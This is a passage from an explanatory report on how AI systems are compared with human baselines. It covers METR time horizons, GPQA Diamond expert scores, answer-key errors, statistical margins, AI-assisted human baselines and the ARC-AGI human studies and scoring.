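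Morris and colleagues expect a Competent narrow system to serve as a tool under full human control, and an Expert one to serve as a consultant that does substantial work when asked. They expect fully autonomous agents to become likely only with general systems at the Exceptional level or above. That is a far higher standard than people set for each other, since the median accountant works largely unsupervised.

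Part of the difference is that an accountant's employer takes abilities besides accounting for granted. Morris and colleagues list some of them as requirements for autonomy, including knowing when to ask for help and understanding what other people want. A high rank in accounting alone would not show that a system has either ability.

### Reliable or occasional

An accountant who balances the books only every other month can do the task, but not reliably enough to keep the job. METR's *time horizon* is the most widely used measure that makes this distinction between ability and reliability explicit. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a system completes at a stated success rate. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take skilled people two hours. The system itself may take much less time, or more.

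Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30, took about eight hours. METR recruited professionals with around five years' experience on average and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for working quickly.

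Kwa and colleagues define a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the length is two hours. They chose the geometric mean because it predicted the models' success better than the ordinary average did.

They then had each AI model attempt each task about eight times and converted every result to a success or a failure. For seven open-ended research tasks, the pass mark was the average score of people who had worked on them for seven to nine hours. The time horizon itself therefore depends on human-based thresholds, one for each of these seven tasks.

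The last step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length. METR uses a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If *t* is the time a task takes people, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The fit gives *h* and *b* for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *b* controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR finds the 80% time horizon by reading off the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

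### What the gap between 50% and 80% implies

On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the curve. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and 50% means even odds. The longer time is 10.7 times the shorter one, or about 3.4 doublings, so each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by about a third. In the formula, *b* is about 0.58.

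| Time a task takes people | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Because the slope is gentle, a small change in the required success rate greatly changes the length of task the model can handle. A user who needs 90% success could rely on the model only for tasks of about seven minutes. The same curve puts 99% success at tasks of about seven seconds, though that figure is calculated rather than measured.

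In the Q&A accompanying *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it doesn't report a time horizon for 99% success because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The horizon for 50% success is much easier to measure, but that doesn't mean succeeding half the time is good enough.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has been wider for some recent models than for earlier ones. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. On METR's newer set of tasks, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 37 seconds, a ratio of nearly six. In February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a ratio of nearly 14. Between these two models,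 the 50% horizon grew about 250-fold and the 80% horizon about 100-fold.

These ratios are rough. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons, lowering them by up to 20%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR describes the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar, but the 80% horizon is a better guide to how much work a model can do dependably, and even that allows one failure in five. If a job has ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success and no chance to correct errors, the job succeeds about 11% of the time.

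A pass at 50% may still be enough for work that someone can check easily, such as fixing a bug when a test will show whether the fix works. It may also be enough to cause concern about misuse, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. Kwa and colleagues write that they cannot rule out catastrophic harm from a system that completes month-long tasks even half the time.

### Half the tasks, or half the attempts?

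A 50% success rate could mean that a model always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest, or that it has a 50% chance on every task. METR says actual results fall between the two. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The difference is large for users. If every task were a coin toss, three attempts would give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. With GPT-5's pattern, the chance is 62.5% if the tasks with mixed results are treated as coin tosses, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks the model always fails. But a user who learned to recognise the tasks it always completes could rely on it within that limited range, which isn't visible from the average.

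There are similar doubts about the slope. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an AI agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, compared with 27 minutes on METR's curve.

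Ord has since given up the idea and concluded that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that success rates across different tasks cannot establish this either. Suppose a model has a high risk of failing per minute on some tasks and a low risk on others. Nearly all its successes on long tasks will come from the low-risk ones, so its overall risk will appear to fall with task length even if the risk is constant within every task. Ord had noted this possibility. Running the same tasks repeatedly could help distinguish the two explanations.

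Human results also suggest that a wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is not a reliable sign of immaturity. *Within-task hazards* cites curves that Hamilton fitted to humans and models. On a curve with the shape he found for humans, the 80% horizon would be about 21 times shorter than the 50% horizon, while for leading models the ratio would be between 3.5 and 7. Human success rates start to fall on fairly short tasks but then fall more slowly than models' as tasks get longer. Experienced professionals may fail a short task because they lack one piece of knowledge or lose interest, and neither has much to do with the task's length.

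Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% time horizon of only about an hour and a half for METR's human professionals, although METR paid them to work for up to eight hours on a task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because people who gave up early could move on to tasks that would earn them more. Even so, it shows that a model with a five-hour time horizon is not "as reliable as a person on five-hour tasks", since METR bases task lengths only on the people who succeeded.

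### How far to trust the human times

Evidence of how long a task takes people is weaker for longer tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The time horizon of Opus 4.5 on this set was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

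Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed longer often gave up. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with the failures included, and time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. He also estimated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every time horizon by 2.3. For Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, the range would be about two to eleven hours.

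The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in all his variations. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor shifts every model's horizon by that factor, so the trend stays the same. Such an error matters little to forecasters, but it does matter to someone who wants to know whether a particular model can do a day's work.

Missing context has the opposite effect. METR's hired testers were new to each task, while people who do such work for a living usually know the project already. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference on a few real problems from METR's own code. The code's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would have predicted, and much less often than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

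If the same ratio applied throughout, Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes would correspond to 16 to 58 minutes of a maintainer's work, and its 27 minutes at 80% to about 1.5 to 5.5 minutes. The ratio probably exaggerates the effect for METR's main tasks, which are designed to need little background knowledge. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelance contractor. On the previous ladder, that person is a skilled adult but not yet a practitioner settled in the job.

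The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within this range, so a small change in its success rate could change its horizon substantially.

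Mature competence also has to be broad, but most of the tasks behind these figures are ones a program can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

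The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that real work is far messier than METR's tasks and that AI systems do much worse at it. He points to OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the 80% time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. The slower growth could partly reflect a change in the work, since companies choose which tasks to give their models and may choose harder ones as the models improve. But an employer deciding what to delegate would learn more from a model's success rate on the employer's own tasks than from a time horizon measured on someone else's.

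## Which people should supply the baseline, and under what conditions?

The time METR recorded for people to fix a bug depended heavily on whether they already knew the code. Human scores on written tests also depend on who takes them. Testers can choose from at least three human scores for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. These scores are about 22%, 70% and 81%, and whether an AI system passes can depend on which one the testers use.

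### Three human scores for one science test

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the GPQA questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that searching the web would not be enough to answer them. Each question has four options, so guessing would average 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields answered 34% of the wider GPQA set correctly, though they could search the web freely and spent an average of over 30 minutes on each question. People who had a doctorate in the question's field, or were studying for one, scored 65%.

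The Diamond questions were selected from that wider set. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, describes them on its *GPQA Diamond* results page as questions that expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. Experts averaged 81.2% on these questions and non-experts 21.9%, according to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which has collected human baselines for 17 benchmarks.

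Both scores partly reflect how the questions were selected. The designers kept a question only if at least two of the three non-experts missed it, so the non-experts' average could not exceed 33%. It fell below the 25% expected from guessing because the designers had removed most of the questions that these non-experts got right. The designers also required that both expert validators answer the question correctly, or that one did and the other had made a clear mistake, so the experts' average could not fall below 50%. Their score of 81% means that both were right on about 62% of the questions and only one was right on the rest.

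The 70% figure comes from different people, experts with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited to answer the Diamond questions for comparison with its o1 model, announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). They scored 69.7%, or "just under 70%" in the news report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

Selection probably explains much of the gap between 81% and 70%. When an expert guessed well or happened to have written a thesis on the topic, the question was more likely to enter the Diamond set, and that correct answer counted toward the expert average. The new experts had no such advantage, so they would be expected to score lower even if they were equally able. The two groups may also have differed in ability or effort, but OpenAI did not report how many people it tested, how long they had or what they were paid. The 70% is still the fairer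 bar because an AI system, like the new experts, had no part in choosing the questions.

The choice of experts mattered in September 2024, when OpenAI announced that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on this test. With one attempt per question, o1 scored 77.3%, which beat the experts who scored 69.7% but not those who scored 81.2%. Its score also varied by subject, from 92.8% in physics to 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. The announcement didn't give the experts' scores by subject, so readers can't tell from it whether o1 beat chemists at chemistry.

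The leading models have since beaten all of these baselines. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) notes that GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023. By 1 September 2026 the best results on Vals AI's list were 95.45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 95.20% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 94.70% for Grok 4.6, and the company had stopped running the test on new models. All 138 entries on the list beat the non-experts, 96 beat the lower expert score and 65 beat the higher one. The 31 entries that beat only the lower expert score are therefore better than experts by one baseline and worse by the other.

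### Crowd workers, students and champions

GPQA is unusual in having two measured expert scores. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's collection shows how varied the people behind other baselines are.

| Benchmark | Content | Source of the human score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | Crowd workers | 34.5% |
| MMLU | Same | Designers' estimate for experts | 89.8% |
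| MATH | Competition mathematics | One doctoral student in computer science | 40% |
| MATH | Same | One three-time olympiad gold medallist | 90% |
| OSWorld | Tasks on a desktop computer | Computer science students new to the software | 72.4% |
| FrontierMath | Research-grade mathematics | About 40 people in teams, pooled | 35% |

On MMLU, which also has four options per question, the crowd workers scored less than ten points above chance. A system could beat them and still know very little law or medicine. The expert figure is a better target, but it is an estimate, because no group of experts took the test. OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-4o and 90.8% for o1, which puts the two models on opposite sides of the expert figure. That figure could easily be wrong by more than a point or two.

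The MATH baselines are real scores, but each comes from one person, so neither describes a group. GPT-4o's 60.3% is well above the doctoral student's score and well below the medallist's. Another doctoral student might have scored 25% or 65%, and we can't tell from one result.

OSWorld tested people who were good with computers but had not used the programs in its tasks. A system that scores 75% has done better than these capable beginners. An employer who wants to replace someone who has used the same spreadsheet program every day for years needs a baseline from people with that experience, who would probably score higher.

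Designers also tend to give easy tests to ordinary people and hard tests to specialists, which can distort combined results. The Policy Lab placed groups of people and AI models on one capability scale using their scores across many benchmarks. When it included tests of common sense, the average human ranked above the domain experts. The average people had mostly taken tests that are easy for people but had been hard for AI models, while the experts had taken tests such as GPQA. Dropping 8 of the 38 benchmarks restored the expected order, but most groups still had only two to four scores.

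Several of these groups are open to Romero and colleagues' objection that researchers test whoever is easy to recruit. But for many claims, a narrow group is suitable if it is the right one. A claim about radiologists requires a baseline of radiologists, and adding a representative sample of adults would make that baseline less relevant.

### One person, an average or a team

Designers who test several people can report one person's score, the average, a majority vote or a pooled result. The most generous form of pooling credits the group with every question that any member solved.

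Suppose that five people work separately and that each has the same chance of solving any given question.

| Each person's chance | Average score | At least three of the five correct | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 67% |

A majority vote corrects individual slips on the easier questions. It seldom gets the harder ones right, but on two-thirds of those at least one person in the group has the correct answer. These figures assume that people's errors are independent. If all five share a misconception, they miss the same questions and pooling gains nothing, so real groups usually score between the individual average and the figures in the table.

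A pooled score sets a higher bar because it combines everyone's strengths and leaves out most of their weaknesses. On FrontierMath, for example, teams of mathematics undergraduates and subject experts worked for four and a half hours with internet access and solved 35% of the problems between them. A system that scores 30% misses this bar, yet it may have solved more problems than any single team. A pooled bar suits the claim that a system could replace a whole group, such as a hospital's panel of consultants, but it is much too high for the claim that the system is as good as one consultant.

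On the Policy Lab's scale, which the team limited to technical benchmarks for this comparison, GPT-5 scores 2.81, above domain experts (2.54) and below a "committee" of experts (2.97). The committee's figure is based on only two benchmarks, FrontierMath and a test of financial work on which the "score" is the rate at which experts agreed with each other. The choice of tests may therefore explain as much of the gap between experts and committee as teamwork does.

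Testers can pool a model's answers too. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. OpenAI raised this to 83% by taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem, and to 93% by having a scoring program choose among 1,000. Students sit the exam once and alone, so only the 74% is comparable with a student's score. Similarly, testers who compare a model's single answer with the majority vote of five people hold the model to a higher standard than any one person.

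### The conditions of the test

The same people can score quite differently depending on how the testers treat them. Declerck and colleagues document this for language benchmarks, where instructions, practice, time and pay all varied.

Instructions matter most when the right answer depends on where someone sets the boundary between categories. Annotators for WiC, a SuperGLUE task, had to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the designers deliberately gave them no list of meanings. In one pair, a senator "received severe criticism from his opponent" and a politician received public criticism for a controversial stance. The answer key labels these as different senses of "criticism". A system trained on labelled examples can learn how the designers divide up meanings, but a person without instructions can only guess this.

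Practice can make up for some of the difference in how many examples people and AI systems see. The workers who provided SuperGLUE's human baselines saw 30 practice examples per task, far fewer than the systems trained on. The imbalance may be smaller with today's general models, at least within the test itself. For example, Vals AI gives a model either zero or five worked examples of GPQA questions.

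Time limits can make a test measure speed instead of understanding. In the first version of SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, the designers advised workers to complete five questions in two minutes. The FrontierMath teams had four and a half hours for problems that often take experts hours each. Their score of 35% might have been considerably higher with more time.

Pay affects how hard people try. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay contributed to people's large deficit on ReCoRD, a reading task in SuperGLUE. They report that workers earned about $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD and $23.75 on the tasks that SuperGLUE's designers ran themselves.

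People who don't know they are being compared with an AI may make even less effort. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, revisited a study in which evaluators compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions with those that physicians had posted on Reddit. They rated 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, and 22% of the physicians'. The physicians' replies averaged 52 words, against 211 for ChatGPT, and one read, in full, "The answer simply is no..". These hurried replies are the right comparison for someone deciding whether to ask Reddit or a chatbot, since they are what that person would get on Reddit. But the comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT gave better advice than a doctor would in a consulting room.

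The tools and number of attempts allowed can change a result more than any of these factors. Web access helped GPQA's non-experts very little, but only because the designers had written questions that were hard to answer by searching. Extra attempts greatly helped a system that OpenAI built from o1 and entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. Under the contestants' rules, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points and ranked at the 49th percentile. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 points, enough for a gold medal.

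Testers can't give people and AI systems exactly the same conditions, and sometimes they shouldn't try. A model may read a long contract in seconds, but limiting a lawyer to the same few seconds would reveal nothing about legal skill. It makes more sense to test people under their normal working conditions, test the system under the conditions in which it would be used, and report both sets of conditions.

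Researchers often report human baselines poorly. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) observe in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that machine-learning researchers have lacked an agreed way to measure people. One fault they list is that some researchers do not report how many people they tested or how expert those people were, though their *Author Correction* (2022) slightly revises this passage. Romero and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Wei and others, name three recurring faults: small or convenient samples, different questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

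Declerck and colleagues ask benchmark designers to publish the baseline group's size, background, pay and training, the method of combining answers, and each person's individual answers. With the individual answers, readers can see how far the best person was from the worst, and can calculate a majority vote if the designers used an average, or an average if they used a majority vote. A reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability already requires some of these details.

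### Errors in the answer key

A test-taker who knows more than the person who wrote the answer key will sometimes lose marks for correct answers. If 10 of 200 answers in the key are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores 95% and would fail if the pass mark were 96%.

Errors in the answer key also make experts' scores look more like novices'. Experts lose the mark on nearly every question with a wrong key, while random guessers lose nothing on average because they are as likely to match a wrong key as a right one. The human baseline therefore falls along with the highest score that correct answers can earn, and a system that has learned the test's peculiarities may pass a threshold that careful people failed to reach.

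Declerck and colleagues found such errors in several SuperGLUE tasks, including MultiRC, where DeBERTa had its largest lead over people. One MultiRC question asks what factors change the motion of an object. The answer key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. Understanding the question would not lead a person to that pair of answers, but a system might reach it through accidental patterns in the data.

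Across GPQA's wider question set, expert validators agreed with the question writers 65% of the time, or 74% after allowing for answers that the validators recognised as their own mistakes. The other 26% includes both faulty questions and good questions that were too hard for the validators, so it gives only a rough idea of how many questions are faulty.

The Diamond set is cleaner. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had new experts review its questions and marked 7 of the 198 as unreliable because these experts disagreed with the question writers. If the answer key is wrong on all seven, a perfect test-taker would score 96.5%, about one point above the best model on Vals AI's list. In that case, the differences between the leading models may reflect how well they predict the question writers' mistakes.

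Harder tests are more prone to errors because fewer people can check the answers. When Epoch AI audited FrontierMath, it corrected errors in 42% of the problems, and models' scores rose while their ranking stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The teams' 35% score predates the audit. Anyone comparing it with a score on the corrected problems should first check whether the audit changed any of the problems the teams attempted.

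### How large a difference is convincing?

A human baseline is an estimate, even with suitable people, matched conditions and an error-free answer key. Ten different experts would have had a different average, and the model would have scored differently on a new set of 200 questions.

Suppose a model scores 74% on 200 questions, 4 points above the 70% average of ten experts. The experts' individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, so a typical expert scores roughly 12 points above or below that average.

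The uncertainty in the experts' average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, 12/√10, or 3.8 points. For the model, the uncertainty from having only 200 questions is √(0.74 × 0.26/200), or 3.1 points. Because the two uncertainties are independent, their combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 4.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval gives a margin of error of 9.6 points.

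The difference is therefore 4 points, give or take almost 10. The model could be nearly 6 points worse than experts of this kind or nearly 14 points better. It passes if the rule is "exceed the experts' average" but fails if the rule is "be clearly better than the experts".

Even with an unlimited number of experts, the margin would be about 6 points because the test has only 200 questions, so a 4-point lead would be too small to settle the matter. With 1,000 questions and 100 experts, the margin would fall to about 3.6 points, and a 4-point lead would be just large enough. If everyone answers the same questions, testers can also compare the results question by question, which usually narrows the margin because a hard set of questions lowers both scores.

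o1's lead over OpenAI's experts on GPQA Diamond was 7.6 points. The model's own margin on 198 questions was about 6 points, before adding anything for the experts. If those experts were as few and as varied as the ten in the example, the combined margin would have been more than 9 points. The announcement of a model that surpassed human experts may well have been right, but the published numbers did not establish it.

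Older results have the same weakness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions in SuperGLUE, Declerck and colleagues list a score of 89.0 for people and 92.4 for the best of five leading systems. The systems answered the full test, while the human score came from 100 questions, about 3% of it. A sample that small has a margin of error of about 6 points, nearly twice the best system's lead.

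### When the people use AI too

Most of these baselines come from people working without AI, but many people now do their jobs with it. Banning AI therefore makes the test less and less like real work, although a baseline from people who use AI no longer measures people alone.

Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) let people use AI assistance in *AppSci-Bench*. The benchmark tests whether a model can build an AI agent for a business, starting from a vague request and questioning a simulated client about what is needed. Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a flexible limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, a programming assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8. Srivastava and colleagues compared each human attempt with the average of three successful attempts by Opus 4.8 on its own.

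| Purpose of the agent | Weaker person's score | Stronger person's score | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check supplier invoices | 99 | 99 | 72 |
| Summarise customer calls | 45 | 74 | 64 |
| Find policy violations | 43 | 66 | 35 |
| Make presentation slides | 43 | 64 | 70 |
| Handle airline bookings | 56 | 68 | 61 |
| Answer questions about customer records | 51 | 70 | 65 |
| Help bank customers | 9 | 21 | 9 |

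The choice of statistic matters as much here as in any unaided test. Opus 4.8 beats the average of the two people on three tasks but beats the stronger person only on the slides.

Both sides of the comparison include Opus 4.8, so it measures roughly what a person adds to the model. People may help partly by asking better questions. They drew out 83% of the client's requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for the best model, Opus 5.

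The estimate is rough because the model worked alone and in different software from the assistant people used. This software, called a harness, manages a model's prompts, memory and tools, and can have a large effect on its score. On a measure that rewards consistency, Opus 5 scored 59.1% in Claude Code and 44.7% in Srivastava and colleagues' harness when told to test and improve its own work. Without those instructions, it scored slightly higher in their harness. Some of the difference between the people and Opus 4.8 may therefore come from Claude Code.

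Baseline participants should sometimes be allowed to use AI. If a company's analysts already use it, a system that would replace them has to match their performance with AI. If the claim is that a machine reasons as well as a person, participants have to work unaided, and testers have to make sure that they do. Otherwise, a crowd worker could paste the questions into a chatbot, and another model's score would be recorded as the "human" score without anyone noticing. Even allowing web search, as GPQA did for its non-experts in 2023, can now give participants AI help, because search engines often answer queries with AI-written text.

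Assisted baselines also go out of date quickly. People who took a test with Opus 4.8 would probably score higher if they repeated it with Opus 5. Suppose a new model scores ten points higher than its predecessor on its own and also raises its users' scores by ten points. If it must match those users to pass, it will fail by the same margin as its predecessor did, but it might pass if the baseline came from people who used the older model.

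## What happened when the ARC-AGI tests were scored against people?

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, in 2019. He and his colleagues have since built two successors, and they want all three tests to be easy for people and hard for AI systems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and has published human scores of 98% for the first version and 100% for the other two. These scores measure different things, and a typical person scores well below all of them.

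### ARC-AGI-1: two testers, a crowd and a prize

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by making every object fall to the bottom. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts.

Two people tried the 100 private tasks, which the designers keep secret for official scoring, and scored 97% and 98% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024*, 2024). They missed different tasks, so together they solved all 100. ARC Prize's leaderboard attributes the 98% to a "Human Panel", although it is one person's score.

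Crowd workers did much worse in *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024), which tested 1,729 people on the 800 public tasks. They averaged 76.2% on the 400 training tasks and 64.2% on the 400 harder evaluation tasks. Yet for 99% of the evaluation tasks, at least one of the ten workers assigned to the task solved it. The human score therefore depends heavily on whether it measures the average worker or the pooled crowd. The private tasks have generally been harder than the public evaluation tasks, so the average worker would probably have scored below 64% on them.

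In 2024 the foundation offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85% on the private tasks. That threshold is 21 percentage points above the crowd workers' average and 13 below the better of the two testers, so a system could win the prize without matching either tester.

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on another hidden set of 100 tasks at an estimated cost of $200 per task, and 88% at $20,000 per task. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) write in *ARC-AGI-2* that the model surpassed "the nominal human baseline" for the first time. The higher score was above the crowd workers' score and the prize mark, but ten points below the better tester's. "Nominal" is fair because the designers had no official baseline for the hidden tasks from people tested under consistent conditions.

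o3 did not win the prize. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize promised to keep the competition open until an efficient, open-source system scored 85%. The score was only one of the conditions for passing.

### ARC-AGI-2: every task solved, but by whom?

The second version keeps the grids but makes the rules more complex. Its designers ran their own human study, in which 407 people attended 90-minute sessions in a conference room. Participants received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each task they solved. They attempted 1,848 test pairs, each consisting of a new grid and its correct answer. About a third of the tasks had more than one test pair.

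A task could enter the benchmark only if at least two people had each solved at least one of its test pairs within two attempts. ARC Prize's leaderboard shows the result as a human score of 100%. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* says its author knows of nobody who has solved all 120 of the semi-private tasks, the hidden set on which ARC Prize tests commercial models.

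People also cite several lower human scores. The 75%, 66% and 62% in the table come from Chollet and colleagues. The 60% appears on ARC Prize's website, and another forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, describes it as the average for "typical humans off the street". The 53% is the first post's own estimate.

| Human score | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved, fully or in part |
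| 75% | Successful attempts, with results grouped by task |
| 66% | Test pairs solved out of those attempted, after selection of the tasks |
| 62% | The same, including tasks that the designers later dropped |
| 60% | The average person, on an unspecified set of tasks |
| 53% or less | The average person on the 120 semi-private tasks |

The post's author reached 53% by reading from a chart that an average of about 4.8 people had solved each semi-private task. ARC Prize had said that nine or ten people attempted each task on average, and 4.8 out of 9 is 53%. The estimate is sensitive to the number of attempts per task. The whole study had 13,405 attempts on 1,848 test pairs, or about 7.3 per pair. If the semi-private tasks averaged only that many attempts, the estimate would be 66%.

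Whether GPT-5.2 passed depends on which human score is used as the threshold. It scored 52.9%, which is roughly level with the lowest estimate for the average person, 7 points below the website's average, and 47 points below the leaderboard's "human" score.

Pay may have lowered people's results, as it did in METR's study, because $5 per solved task rewarded people for skipping the hard ones. The post's author also wondered whether some tasks had several valid answers, in which case even a perfect reasoner would lose marks for giving a valid answer other than the expected one. A later version of Gemini Deep Think scored 85%, which suggests that most tasks have an answer that a good reasoner can find in two attempts.

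### ARC-AGI-3: one attempt at an unfamiliar game

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, which ARC Prize calls environments. Players see a grid of coloured cells and a few controls but get no instructions. They have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then complete a series of levels that generally get harder. Twenty-five environments are public and the other 110 are hidden. Half of the hidden ones are in a semi-private set for testing commercial models.

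ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a study of 458 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every environment they finished. Nobody told them that the study was related to AI. ARC Prize wanted to measure how people learn something new, so it gave participants a single attempt at each environment, though they could restart their current level. ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives a larger total of 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts on 414 candidate environments.

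Ten people tried each ARC-AGI-3 environment, according to the paper. The designers accepted an environment only if at least two people, working independently, finished all its levels. They revised or dropped the rest. This rule is the basis for ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3.

In the results ARC Prize published for the 25 public environments, people finished 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten players finished the easiest environment, r11l, but 2 of 14 finished bp35. Only six environments were finished by more than half of their players.

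The 42% finishing rate may understate what people can do. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although testers did not prompt players to stop until 20 minutes. Most of those who failed had therefore given up early, and some might have succeeded with more time or a stronger incentive to persist. Many also came close to finishing. In bp35, for example, at least six of the players who failed completed seven or eight of the nine levels. However, the designers made the public environments easier than the hidden ones, so the finishing rate on the hidden ones may well be lower.

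### How hard can an environment be and still pass?

A panel of ten is small enough for luck to affect which environments enter the benchmark. Suppose one person in ten can finish an environment. The chance that nobody on the panel finishes it is 0.9^10, or 34.9%. The chance that exactly one person does is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9, or 38.7%. In the remaining 26.4% of cases, at least two people finish and the environment passes.

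| Share of people who can finish | Chance that at least two of ten do |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 99% |

If the designers had tested 100 environments that only one person in ten could finish, about 26 would have entered the benchmark as "solvable by humans". If they had returned the other 74 to the developers and the revisions had made them no easier, a second panel would have passed about 20 more. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* raises the same problem with the two-person rule for the second version.

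The rule is useful because a game that two strangers finish without instructions has a discoverable goal and no bug that makes it impossible. Designers need to know this before they can count a failure against an AI system. But the resulting 100% describes the environments. It comes from pooling the panel's results in close to the most generous way, so it is a poor guide to how a typical member would score.

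### From moves to a score

ARC Prize does not score AI systems by the share of environments they finish. It counts the actions that a system takes on each level and compares them with a human baseline. If *h* is the human action count and *a* is the AI system's, the level score is

(h/a)²

up to a maximum. A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for as long as it likes before making one.

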